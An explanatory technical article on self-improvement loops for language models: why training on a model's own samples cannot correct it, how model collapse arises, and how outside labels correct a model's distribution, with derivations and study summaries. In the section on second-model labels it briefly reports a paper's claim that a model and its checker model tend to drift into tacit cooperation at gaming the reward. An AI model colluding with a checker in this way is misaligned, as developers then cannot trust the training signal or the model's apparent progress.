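# Grounded self-improvement: how training on outside labels corrects a model's distribution

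## What is a self-improvement loop, and what makes one grounded?

A self-improvement loop is a repeated procedure in which a language model generates outputs and its developers then train it on some or all of them. These loops are attractive because expert-written text is slow and expensive to get, whereas a model can keep generating proofs, programs and answers for as long as its developers pay for computing. But the model's text contains the model's mistakes, and generating more of it doesn't show which parts are wrong. Many loops therefore add a check from outside the model, such as a known answer, a test result or a person's judgement. Loops with such a check are *grounded*. Given a measure of how far a model is from the truth, we can say fairly exactly how much the check can help it.

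### Models, samples and loss

In the technical sense a language model is a system that takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, use the opening "So long and thanks for", after which their example model puts 0.44 on "all", 0.33 on "the", 0.15 on "your" and 0.08 on "that". To generate text, a computer draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "all", the model puts 0.77 on "the", so the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. (Real models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but nothing here depends on that.)

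Multiplying in this way to the end of the text gives the probability of each complete output. For a fixed prompt (the text the user supplies), the model therefore defines a probability distribution over outputs, which we call Q. A sample is one draw from Q. P is the true distribution, the one the model ought to have for that prompt. If the prompt is a sum, P puts all its probability on correct answers. If the prompt asks for something that varies, P matches the real frequencies.

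Training usually works by lowering the log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually occurred. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half costs one bit and a probability of one eighth costs three. Suppose a prompt asks whether a day in some town was wet or dry, rain falls there on 80 days in 100, and the model gives each answer 0.5. Every day then costs the model one bit. A model with the right probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, would pay 0.72 bits on average, and no model can do better than that without knowing more about the particular day. The difference of 0.28 bits is the KL divergence:

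KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)] = 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.28

KL(P||Q) is the average extra log-loss from predicting data from P with the model Q. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and it is infinite if Q gives no probability to something that P produces. Swapping P and Q can change the value, which becomes 0.32 in this example.

Most outputs are longer than one word. Asked for an entry from the town's weather log, the model might write "Drizzle until noon", "Clear, light wind", or any of thousands of other lines. A label is a statement about an output or a prompt, such as "wet" or "dry" for a log entry, the correct answer for a question, or "passed its tests" for a program. The label marginal is how often each label occurs under a distribution, found by adding up the probabilities of all the outputs that carry the label. In the town P(wet) = 0.8, and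 for the model Q(wet) = 0.5. A model might write entirely natural entries for both rainy and dry days and still have this marginal wrong, and a rain gauge can reveal the error even though it produces no text. V(y) is the distribution that the labels in a loop come from. It agrees with P about the labels if the gauge works and the days are typical, but it can also differ from P.

### One round of a loop

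In each round, the model, Q, generates outputs in response to prompts. Some procedure then labels the outputs, or keeps some and discards the rest. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the chosen outputs more probable and, in many methods, the rejected ones less probable. The resulting model, R, replaces Q and generates the next batch.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) ran such a loop on three text games: tic-tac-toe, a cut-down form of poker, and a simple negotiation. One model plays both seats, and the prompt states which seat it has. On each turn it writes some reasoning and then a move, and the game engine, the program that implements the rules, reads the move and updates the game. The engine computes rewards only when the game ends, with +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, or 0 for both in a draw. The training code subtracts from each reward the running average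 for that game and seat, since moving first in tic-tac-toe is an advantage regardless of skill. It then shifts the parameters so that turns with better-than-average results become more probable and turns with worse ones less so. The updated model plays the next games against itself, so its opponent has also improved.

After 400 steps of this, Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, improved its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks, most of them mathematical, from 34.0% to 44.5% without training on problems of that kind. The engine's labels cover only games. The gain carried over to mathematics here, but grounding a loop in one task does not guarantee such transfer.

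The outside information in that loop is in the rules of the game, and nobody judged the games themselves. Outside information can also enter a loop at other steps. During generation, the model may consult a search tool, a different model may write some of the samples, or the prompt may include the label so that the model writes something to fit it. During training, developers can mix in text from the real world. After training, someone can test R and decide whether to keep it.

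These routes can matter more than the label does. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the SPIRAL approach to many more games, but before any self-play it trained its model to imitate games played by a much larger one. Most of the improvement came from imitating this teacher, which raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score on a set of 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5. Self-play then raised it to 64.9.

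*CARE* (2026) describes a self-improvement loop for customer-service agents that relies on outside judgement. An external model diagnoses the failures of the model in training, engineers repair faults elsewhere in the system, and a person approves each new version. The paper's stated reason is that a model diagnosing its own failures would reinforce its errors.

Outside prompts do not ground a loop on their own. If people write a thousand exam questions but the model writes the answers, chooses among them and trains on its choices, the loop includes no outside evidence about whether the answers are right.

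### Who sets the value of the label?

A label is exogenous when something other than the model in training determines its value. Economists use the word in much the same way, for a variable whose value comes from outside the model they are studying. The same variable can be exogenous in a small model and endogenous in a larger model that contains the small one, so anyone who calls a label exogenous always has to make clear which loop they mean.

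In self-play, the model makes all the moves, so it affects how often each seat wins, but it cannot affect how a finished game is scored. In tic-tac-toe, for example, three crosses in a row count as a win for crosses, whatever probability Q puts on that result.

The case is less clear when a language model also writes the games, as with the 26 new ones that Li and colleagues added. Fixed code assigns the rewards and controls what each player sees, but the language model writes the rule for who has won. The label is still exogenous to the self-play loop, because each game must pass its checks before training uses it, and the student's moves cannot change the rule afterwards. The rule could still differ from the intended one, so a second model from another family programs the same game from the same written description, and the game is rejected if the two versions disagree about any outcome.

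A proof checker gives a cleaner example. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Its main training used about 80 million formal problems, which another language model had translated from about a million problems in ordinary mathematical prose. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, and each attempt ended in a proof or disproof that Lean had verified, or in a timeout. A bad translation doesn't make the label wrong, because the result is still a definite formal statement and Lean still accepts only valid proofs of it. A timeout is a weaker label, because it shows only that this network failed with this much search and leaves open whether the statement is true.

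A model can also be trained on its own grades. In one version, the model answers a question many times, the most frequent answer becomes the label, and training rewards the samples that match it. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) analyses this method and several related ones. Suppose Q puts 0.6 on one wrong answer and 0.3 on the right one. With enough samples, the label will almost always be the wrong answer, and training will push its probability above 0.6. Other versions reward the model directly for high confidence. In both cases, the reward depends only on Q. Such a loop can still help where the model's most probable answer tends to be right, but it will also reward a mistake that the model makes most of the time.

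No person judges outputs in any of these three cases, so human involvement is a poor test of whether a label is exogenous. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) rank training methods on five levels by how far people have withdrawn from the loop. The middle level covers rewards that no longer rely mainly on human judgement, including a model's confidence, the agreement among its samples, formal proof checking and game outcomes. They subdivide this level by whether the evidence for the reward is a property of the model, a stored reference answer, or an observable consequence in some environment. This subdivision tracks exogeneity because the model's own statistics are endogenous, while a reference answer or an environment can supply a label from outside.

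A label that comes from a second model is harder to classify. *CARE* treats an external model's diagnosis as independent judgement. *Survival is the Only Reward* (2026) is stricter and requires that the selection signal not reduce to the preferences of either the model or a checker model, because such pairs tend to drift into tacit cooperation at gaming the reward. Under the definition above, a separately trained judge is exogenous as long as training the student does not change it. Such a judge can still be inaccurate, and the stricter rule is better read as a warning about its accuracy when the student is optimized against it. A frozen copy of the student gives verdicts that don't depend on the student's latest parameters, but it makes the same mistakes the student was making a few rounds ago, so it seems best to count those verdicts as the student's own.

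### Three kinds of loop

A method can count as self-improvement whether or not it is grounded. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a technical overview by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), defines self-improvement as a model repeatedly improving its own capabilities without continuous human supervision. It explicitly allows teachers, verifiers, critics and reward models to take part. SPIRAL and majority voting both qualify. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), defines an improved system as one that is better according to some evaluator, so anyone using that definition at least has to ask which evaluator it is.

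Here, "grounding" means only corrective information from outside the model, so Lean can ground a loop even though it has no contact with anything the word "apple" refers to. The word also has other meanings. Jurafsky and Martin use it for what a model can gain from vision or from interaction with the real world, and philosophers use it for the problem of how words get their meanings.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) offers a more useful classification, with three types of loop. In a *closed distributional* loop, the current model generates the examples and its successor is trained mainly to match them. In an *externally evaluated* loop, the model may still generate nearly everything, but a set of rules, an environment, a verifier or a measurement provides an independent criterion for selection.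 SPIRAL and AlphaProof are examples, as is a system that rewrites programs and keeps the versions that run faster on a trusted benchmark. In a *mechanism-seeking* loop, the system forms an explicit hypothesis, such as an equation or a causal model, derives consequences that its data did not already contain, and uses observation or formal checking to choose among rival hypotheses. Given records of pendulums, for example, it might propose that the period grows with the square root of the length, then predict the period for a length nobody has tried.

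A mechanism-seeking loop still needs the measurement of that new pendulum, so in terms of labels it is a special case of external evaluation. The difference is that the system helps design the test. Zenil and colleagues think this matters for open-ended science, where, unlike in chess, there is no fixed score in advance and someone has to work out what to measure. They also point out that outside information need not be human text. A failed experiment can correct a model, while a large body of real writing may correct very little if the model already represents its content.

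The self-grading model fits none of the three neatly. Majority voting favours Q's most frequent answer instead of reproducing Q, so the successor differs from its predecessor, but no independent criterion selects the answers. Zenil and colleagues' broader notion of a closed loop covers this case. They call a loop closed to the extent that its targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same model family, with no independent signal of correctness. A wholly closed loop is ungrounded, whether training copies the model's distribution or sharpens it around the answers the model already prefers. Copying is simpler to analyse, and model collapse, the loss of rare outputs or of quality over successive rounds, first drew attention in that setting.

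## What happens when a model trains only on its own samples?

Suppose a training loop uses no labels, filters or outside text. The current model, Q, generates samples, and training fits a successor, R, to them. If the training is exact, R is the same as Q. Real training is inexact, so R differs from Q, but nothing in the loop steers that change towards the truth.

### Why exact copying changes nothing

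Training on samples from Q adjusts R to lower its average log-loss on them. With unlimited samples that average is −Σ Q(x) log R(x), and adding and subtracting Σ Q(x) log Q(x) splits it in two:

−Σ Q(x) log R(x) = −Σ Q(x) log Q(x) + Σ Q(x) log [Q(x)/R(x)] = H(Q) + KL(Q||R)

H(Q) is the entropy of Q, the average log-loss that Q has on its own samples. It doesn't depend on R, so training can reduce only the KL divergence. To see that this is never negative, take natural logarithms and use the fact that ln z ≤ z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. Summing over the outputs that Q can produce,

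−KL(Q||R) = Σ Q(x) ln [R(x)/Q(x)] ≤ Σ R(x) − Σ Q(x) ≤ 0

The divergence is therefore smallest, at zero, when R = Q. Zenil and colleagues describe pure self-imitation as an identity operation for this reason.

In the town where rain falls on 80 days in 100, the model that gives "wet" a probability of 0.5 writes wet and dry log entries equally often. Its average loss on its own samples is 1 bit per entry if it stays at 0.5, but would be 1.32 bits if it moved to the correct 0.8, so training on these samples penalises the right answer.

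The same result holds for a single training step. Training follows gradients, and the gradient of log Q(x), written ∇ log Q(x), is the direction in which to move the parameters to make x more probable. Averaged over the model's own samples, it vanishes:

Σ Q(x) ∇ log Q(x) = Σ Q(x) [∇Q(x)/Q(x)] = ∇ Σ Q(x) = ∇ 1 = 0

Probabilities must add up to one, so a training step that makes one output more likely makes others less likely. When a model trains on its own samples, these changes cancel on average. Suppose the town model has one parameter, the log-odds of "wet". Each wet entry pushes it up by 1 − Q(wet), and each dry entry pushes it down by Q(wet). At Q(wet) = 0.5, both pushes are 0.5 and the model produces wet and dry entries equally often, so the average push is zero. If the entries came from real days, 80% of which are wet, the average push would be 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3 upwards.

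Neither proof involves P, so both apply equally to good and bad models. Both assume that the samples are drawn with the model's own probabilities. A sampler that favours likely outputs, such as one at low temperature, gives R a different distribution to copy. R must also be able to represent Q. It can when training continues from Q's own parameters, but a smaller successor may not be able to.

### What finite samples add

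A hundred entries sampled from the town model will rarely include exactly 50 that say "wet". If 54 do, and training fits them perfectly, the next model gives "wet" a probability of 0.54, and the count in its own hundred entries varies around 54 instead of 50.

We can work out how fast this wandering uses up variety. Let the diversity of a distribution be 1 − Σ Q(x)², the chance that two independent draws from it differ. Draw N samples from Q and let their observed frequencies be R. Now make two draws from R. With probability 1/N they pick the same one of the N samples and must agree. Otherwise they pick two separate samples from Q, which differ as often as any two draws from Q do. So

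expected diversity of R = (1 − 1/N) × diversity of Q

With N = 100 samples per round, each round removes an average of 1% of the remaining diversity. Since 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.50, half is gone after about 69 rounds. With a million samples per round, losing half would take about 693,000 rounds, so a short loop with large samples loses almost nothing by this measure. Rare outputs disappear sooner. An output with probability 0.01 has a 37% chance of being absent from a hundred draws, and once its frequency is zero, it can't return.

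On average, though, each output's share stays the same, because the expected frequency of x in the sample is exactly Q(x). This makes the share a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. If the rounds continue with N fixed, one output eventually becomes the only one the model produces, and each output's chance of being that one equals its starting share. Even a town model that starts with the correct 0.8 ends up writing only dry entries in one run out of five.

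Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, proved a similar result for exponential families, a class of statistical models that includes the Poisson distribution. When training maximises the likelihood of the model's own samples, the averages that determine the fit form a martingale and the model ends up with little or no variety. In some of these models, adding a single outside observation per round prevents this collapse, however many samples the model contributes, although the parameters keep fluctuating around values that fit the outside data. Regularisation, a penalty that pulls parameters towards values the designer chooses, can also prevent collapse, but those values may be wrong.

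Undirected drift can't improve the model on average. Suppose the town model moves by 0.1 in a random direction. A move up to 0.6 lowers KL(P||R) from 0.28 to 0.13 bits, while a move down to 0.4 raises it to 0.48. The average is 0.31, which is worse than the original 0.28. In general, KL(P||R) is a convex function of R, so its average over a scatter of models centred on Q can't be below its value at Q. Some rounds do bring the model closer to P, but nothing in the loop identifies them.

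A neural network gives some probability to text it hasn't seen, so unlike a model that only memorises frequencies, it needn't lose an output because one sample lacked it. But neural networks also introduce errors of their own. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes an experiment in which researchers had Qwen3-32B answer prompts from a public chat dataset, sampling at its own probabilities, and then fine-tuned it on the answers. Its score on a test of instruction-following fell at every practical learning rate. The researchers suggest that each finite batch differs slightly from the model's distribution and so gives a non-zero gradient. After a few steps the model is no longer the one that wrote the data, and errors can build up. Because the dataset was fixed, it should in principle have pulled the model back towards its starting point. When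 the researchers gradually reduced the learning rate, the decline stopped, but the score did not recover before training ended.

### Model-collapse experiments

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the phenomenon widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles divided into blocks of 64 tokens. The tuned model then wrote a 64-token continuation of each block, and they trained the next generation on the resulting synthetic dataset, which was as large as the original. They ran the whole procedure five times.

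Perplexity on the original test text measures the damage. It is two to the power of the average log-loss in bits per token, so a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. With no original data kept, perplexity rose from 20 to 28, an increase in log-loss of about half a bit per token. The model had started at 115 before any fine-tuning, so the later generations retained much of what the first one had learned. But their text could be very strange. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

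When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original data in every generation, they found only minor degradation. These runs also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not fully explain the result. The continuations came from beam search, which looks for a highly probable text instead of sampling at the model's own probabilities. Each successor therefore trained on text that distorted its predecessor's distribution, and the experiment can't separate the effects of that distortion from those of finite samples and imperfect training.

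Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if developers keep the old data. They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, sampled a new collection of the same size from the result, and trained a fresh model for the next round. In one arm the new stories replaced the old ones. In the other they accumulated alongside the originals. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, but these were still outside data for the small models.)

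They also extended a mathematical analysis by Dohmatob and colleagues, in which each model is a linear regression fitted to numbers that its predecessor generated, with fresh random noise added every round. If the new numbers replace the old, each round's noise adds fully to the error. If the numbers accumulate, the noise from round i affects only one part in i of the data, so its effect on the fitted coefficients shrinks by a factor of i and its contribution to the squared error by i². The total error is then at most π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error, however long the loop runs.

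Accumulation also gives later models more data. To control for this, the researchers ran a third arm with only synthetic data, using as much in each round as the accumulating arm. The table gives the linear model's error as a multiple of its round 1 error, and the log-loss of a GPT-2 model with nine million parameters. That log-loss was 1.82 in round 1.

| Training data in round n | Linear model: error | Linear model: error at n = 10 | GPT-2: loss at n = 4 |
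|---|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic data only | n | 10 | 2.39 |
| Newest synthetic data only, n times as much | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 2.93 | 2.18 |
| Original data plus all synthetic data so far | 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n² | 1.55 | 1.74 |

More synthetic data slowed the damage, but only training that kept the original data avoided it. When synthetic data replaced the original data, GPT-2's loss reached 2.91 by round 10.

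Longer training is a likelier explanation than self-improvement for the fall in loss from 1.82 to 1.74 under accumulation. The accumulating models saw more text and took more training steps each round, and the first model was probably undertrained. In a version with a fifth of the stories, training on them three times instead of once cut the first-round loss from 2.56 to 1.99 without any synthetic data. In the linear analysis, where there is no undertraining, the error under accumulation never falls below its round 1 level.

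Keeping old data doesn't always stop the decline. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators called variational autoencoders on photographs of faces, error still rose under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. Details such as glasses largely disappeared from the generated faces. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports, citing earlier work, that accumulating a large amount of synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on the real data alone. The original data act as a fixed outside record of P that limits how far the model can drift, but their share of the training set shrinks as synthetic text is added.

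These language models were tiny, and most started from scratch or from a weak base. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) ran the loop on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2, a family of open models. In each of three rounds, the current model generated a billion tokens, starting from either an empty prompt or the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real text, and then continued its pre-training on that output.

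The average score on six benchmarks fell in every setting. After three rounds, the 7B model had dropped from 59.9 to between 58.4 and 59.0, and the 13B model from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6. Perplexity on the original training corpus rose from 11.0 to about 12 for the 7B model and from 9.6 to just over 10 for the 13B model. The one exception was the 13B model after one round of training on text written from an empty prompt, when its perplexity improved to 9.3. "Collapse" is a strong word for losses this small, but the models did not improve overall either.

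The researchers also tried filtering. The 7B model generated three times as much text as it needed, and they kept only the third that was most probable under the model, least probable or in between. After one round, the average scores were between 59.5 and 59.9, so the best filter only returned the model to its starting score.

To check whether the training settings caused the decline, Nakamura and colleagues repeated one round with a billion tokens of real text from the corpus used in the second stage of OLMo-2's training. The 7B model's average rose to 60.6 with real text, compared with 59.7 with its own text. The 13B model stayed at 65.3 with real text and fell to 64.5 with its own. Real text also lowered perplexity at both sizes, while the models' own text raised it, so the settings alone can't explain the decline.

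The paper attributes the decline mainly to the quality of the synthetic text. GPT-4o judged the original corpus better than the synthetic one in most comparisons, by a margin that grew with each round, whereas a measure of diversity had no consistent relation to the scores. Poor text explains why the models didn't improve, but it can't fully explain why they got worse, because exact training on samples from Q returns Q however poor the samples are. Some of the decline must come from inexact training, probably of the kind that Thinking Machines describe. The paper also concludes that successful self-improvement elsewhere depends on outside intelligence that people have added to the pipeline. The results are consistent with that conclusion, but the experiments didn't test any such pipeline.

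### Why a model's own output is not evidence

The identity shows that training on self-generated text gives a model no useful direction on average. A model that treats its own output as evidence can also become certain of something without good reason. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a game to explain how this happens.

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog, and each box is equally likely to have the prize. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew. Every opened box in these records contains a prize, so the model learns, correctly, that if the expert opens box 1, then box 1 has the prize.

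Now the model plays, with no information about where the prize is. It imitates the expert's choices by picking a box at random, say box 1. If it then treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, though the real chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The location of the prize is a *confounder*, a hidden cause of both the expert's choice and the result, but it has no effect on the model's choice.

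The remedy is to distinguish two calculations. Let θ be the prize's location and a the chosen box. *Conditioning* on a means asking what is likely in cases where a occurred, which makes a evidence about θ. *Intervening*, written do(a), means asking what is likely if someone sets a without regard to θ, so that beliefs about θ stay as they were:

- conditioning: P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1
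- intervening: P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

Once the box is open, its contents are real evidence in either case. A model can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it chose them.

This game closely parallels resampling. Before the model picks a box, it assigns each location a probability of one half. Afterwards, it is certain of box 1 in half of all games and of box 2 in the other half. Its belief is unchanged on average, just as an output's expected share is under resampling, but each game ends in a confident belief that nothing supports.

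Observations don't always correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that conditions on its own pull multiplies the odds that this arm is the best, relative to any other, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the arm then fails to pay, the model multiplies the odds by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The odds still double overall, so even a losing pull strengthens the model's belief that the arm is the best. In one run, the model pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds, although it paid only five times. The model favoured a wrong arm in two of the three runs where it conditioned on its pulls. In all three runs where it treated pulls as interventions, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end. Three runs prove little,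 but the arithmetic shows why the difference arises.

A language model's actions are the words it writes. A person's assertion often reflects knowledge that the text doesn't show. The model can write the same sentence without that knowledge, and if it then treats the sentence as if a person had written it, it will draw the same false inference as in the box game. Ortega and colleagues argue that this also applies to training. If a model's text goes into a web corpus and the model trains on that corpus again, the training will only confirm its biases.

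Zenil and colleagues tested a loop of this kind with 48 short hidden rules, each of which generates a sequence of bits. The learner saw the first eight bits and kept a set of candidate rules that fitted them. In one arm, it then added a bit predicted by its current favourite rule to its evidence in each of 14 rounds. Its accuracy on the true continuation ended at 54%, close to both chance and its starting level. In another arm, each added bit was the true value at a randomly chosen position, and accuracy reached 99%. Both learners agreed with all the evidence they had accepted throughout, so that agreement could not show whether they were improving.

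### An early way to supply the missing evidence

Ortega and colleagues also propose a training method that uses a different signal for each kind of event to teach a model to treat its own actions as interventions.

When the model predicts an observation, the environment provides the actual response, and training lowers the model's log-loss on that response. This is called *factual teaching*. In the box game, the model opens a box and finds a prize about half the time, so it learns to predict a prize with probability one half.

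In *counterfactual teaching*, which is used for actions, the model gives its probabilities for the expert's next action, samples an action from them, and carries it out. The expert, who knows the hidden facts, then reveals what they would have done in the same situation, and training lowers the log-loss on that answer. The game continues from the model's action, not the expert's. The model is not rewarded or penalised for the action it sampled, and no gradient passes through that sample.

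Suppose the model opens box 1 and the expert names box 2. The expert's answer depends on where the prize is, not on which box the model opened. Over many games, the model's choice carries no information about the prize, so training removes the false connection between them. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model, given enough training, makes the correct predictions, treating its past actions as interventions and its past observations as evidence. The expert's answers are exogenous labels for situations that the model brought about.

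In the experiment in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024), only the experts know the correct positions of some levers. A model trained on the experts' behaviour learns that any lever an expert has moved must now be in the right position, and it draws the same conclusion about levers it moves itself. Fine-tuning the model on the output of its own simulated agents reduced this delusion. Despite the apparent conflict, this result is compatible with the identity as long as something other than the model determines part of the training records, such as whether a lever really is in the right position. If the model wrote every part of the records, the average gradient would again be zero.

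Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who knows the hidden facts and can respond to whatever the model does, so recorded demonstrations are not enough. If the model opens box 1 in a game where the recorded expert opened box 2, the record doesn't show what follows, and another record that begins with box 1 may come from a game with the prize somewhere else. Ortega and colleagues left open the problem of how to learn from such records. The difficulty matters less when observations soon reveal the hidden facts, because the model's mistaken inferences from its own actions then have little effect.

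## How does an outside label correct the model's distribution?

An outside label is much easier to get than an expert's response to the model's every action. For example, a developer can train a better model by combining a rain gauge's readings with the model's own log entries. An exact formula gives the improvement from one round of this training.

### One round of label-conditioned training

Suppose the label is a function of the output, so that every log entry counts as either wet or dry. Write Q(x|y) for the model's distribution over the outputs that carry label y. For those outputs it equals Q(x)/Q(y), and for all others it is zero. The label source V supplies a label y. The developer then draws an output x from Q(x|y), for instance by sampling the model until an entry with that label appears, and trains on x. If the training is exact, the successor is

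R(x) = Σ_y V(y) Q(x|y)

Each output has only one label, so only one term of the sum is non-zero, and R(x) = Q(x) × V(y)/Q(y). Training therefore multiplies the probability of every output with label y by the same factor, V(y)/Q(y). In the example town, it rains on 80 days in 100, but the model gives "wet" a probability of 0.5. Training makes every wet entry 1.6 times as probable and every dry entry 0.4 times as probable. "Drizzle until noon" and "Heavy showers" both become more common, and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

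If V(y) = Q(y) for every label, all the factors are 1 and R equals Q, so conditioning on labels does not change the model by itself. A developer who lets the model pick a label and then write an entry to fit it gets the same model back, as in any self-sampled training. The change comes entirely from the difference between V and the model's own label marginal.

### How large the gain is

Let P_Y and Q_Y be the label marginals of P and Q. Since P(x) = P(y)P(x|y), and likewise for Q, the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x) is a sum of two logarithms. Averaging over P gives

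KL(P||Q) = KL(P_Y||Q_Y) + Σ_y P(y) KL(P(x|y)||Q(x|y))

The first term is the label error, which comes from writing too many dry entries. The second is the within-label error, which comes from writing dry entries that are unlike real ones.

R has the label marginal V but keeps the model's old distribution within each label. Its label error is therefore KL(P_Y||V), and its within-label error is the same as before. Subtracting one total from the other gives the gain:

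KL(P||Q) − KL(P||R) = KL(P_Y||Q_Y) − KL(P_Y||V) = Σ_y P(y) log [V(y)/Q(y)]

If V = P_Y, training removes all of the label error. With any other V, the model improves exactly when V is closer to P_Y, by this measure, than the model's own label marginal is. The within-label error cancels, so the formula holds however large that error is.

How much a label can correct depends on how finely it distinguishes between outputs. A label that is the same for every output corrects nothing. If the label is the entire text of the output, label-conditioned training with V = P_Y is ordinary training on real text and removes all the error. Splitting a label into finer ones can raise the label error but never lower it, so a finer label with accurate frequencies corrects at least as much as a coarser one.

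### A worked example

In a mountain village, 50% of days are dry, 30% have rain and 20% have snow. A model of the village's weather log writes dry-day entries with probability 0.7, rain entries with probability 0.2 and snow entries with probability 0.1. The table shows the gain from one round with different label sources, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Label source | Dry | Rain | Snow | Gain (nats) |
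|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own marginal | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| True frequencies | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.092 |
| A biased observer | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.071 |
| Equal frequencies | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.023 |
| The model's marginal, squared and rescaled | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.505 |

The biased observer gets all three frequencies wrong but still provides more than three quarters of the possible gain. Equal frequencies contain no information about the village. They help only because the village's weather happens to be more even than the model's distribution, and in a village with 90% dry days they would make that distribution worse.

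Squaring and renormalizing the model's probabilities is a simple stand-in for loops that reward a model's most probable answers. Snow, which was already half as common as it should be, almost disappears. If these were three candidate answers to a question, squaring would raise the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.26 nats if the first was correct and lower it by 0.99 nats if the second was.

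To use the true frequencies, the developer could sample a thousand entries from the model, which would give about 700 dry, 200 rain and 100 snow. The developer would then keep a random 250 of the dry entries, a random 150 of the rain entries and all 100 snow entries, leaving 500 in the right proportions without anyone having to write or correct an entry.

The weather station doesn't need a long record either. Estimating the frequencies of k labels from n observations adds an average label error of about (k − 1)/(2n), as long as n is large enough for every label to appear. With three labels and 100 days of readings, the added error is about 0.01 nats, so most of the 0.092 remains.

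*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) describes an early experiment that used a target of this kind with a real language model. The model was a version of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia biographies, and only 7.4% of the biographies it wrote were of women. Training toward a target of 50% raised the share to 35.6%. The share moved only about two thirds of the way to the target, but the divergence from the target fell by 93%, from 0.647 to 0.043 nats, because KL divergence penalises very small probabilities most heavily. The researchers chose the 50% target rather than measuring it in the world. The formula treats it like any other V, but the change is a gain only relative to a P in which half of all biographies are of women.

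### What the label leaves uncorrected

Suppose that snow settles on half of the village's snowy days, but in the model's snow entries it settles nine times in ten. Everything else the model writes about each kind of day is right. The error within the snow label is 0.511 nats, and snow falls on a fifth of days, so it adds 0.102 to the total error of 0.194. Training on true weather labels removes the other 0.092, but the 0.102 remains however many labels the developer collects.

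The correction makes one frequency less accurate. The original model mentioned settled snow in 9% of entries, close to the true 10%, because it wrote too few snow entries but made the snow settle too often. The corrected model writes twice as many snow entries and makes the snow settle just as often in them, so settled snow appears in 18% of entries. The total divergence still falls, but someone who tracked only settled snow would conclude that training had made the model worse. A label that distinguished settled snow from melted snow would also remove this error.

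Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, also found that a model can match people's overall answer frequencies while poorly capturing how groups differ. They trained Qwen3-4B to answer opinion surveys as a respondent whose age, party and other traits are given in the prompt. One baseline fits the model's answer probabilities directly to human answer frequencies. It reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL divergence) between the model's and people's frequencies from 0.169 to 0.0075. But the model got worse at capturing how groups such as Republicans or older people depart from the overall answers, and the correlation used to measure this fell from 0.218 to 0.077. Another baseline ignored demographics and gave every respondent the same answer probabilities. It matched the frequencies even better, with a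 divergence of 0.0071, but its correlation was about zero.

The paper's own method compares frequencies within each demographic group and rewards the model for matching the individual respondent. It fitted the frequencies less closely, at 0.068, but raised the correlation to 0.329. Group membership acts here as a more detailed label. The experiment covers one model and one survey collection, so these effects may differ in size for other models and surveys.

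### One question with one right answer

Much grounded training uses questions with known answers. The label is the final answer, and both P_Y and V put all their probability on the correct one. R is then the model's distribution restricted to outputs that end in the right answer, and the gain is

−log Q(correct answer) = −log(pass rate)

A question the model gets right half the time is worth 0.69 nats, and one it gets right 1% of the time is worth 4.6 nats. The hardest questions are worth the most, as long as the model sometimes answers them correctly.

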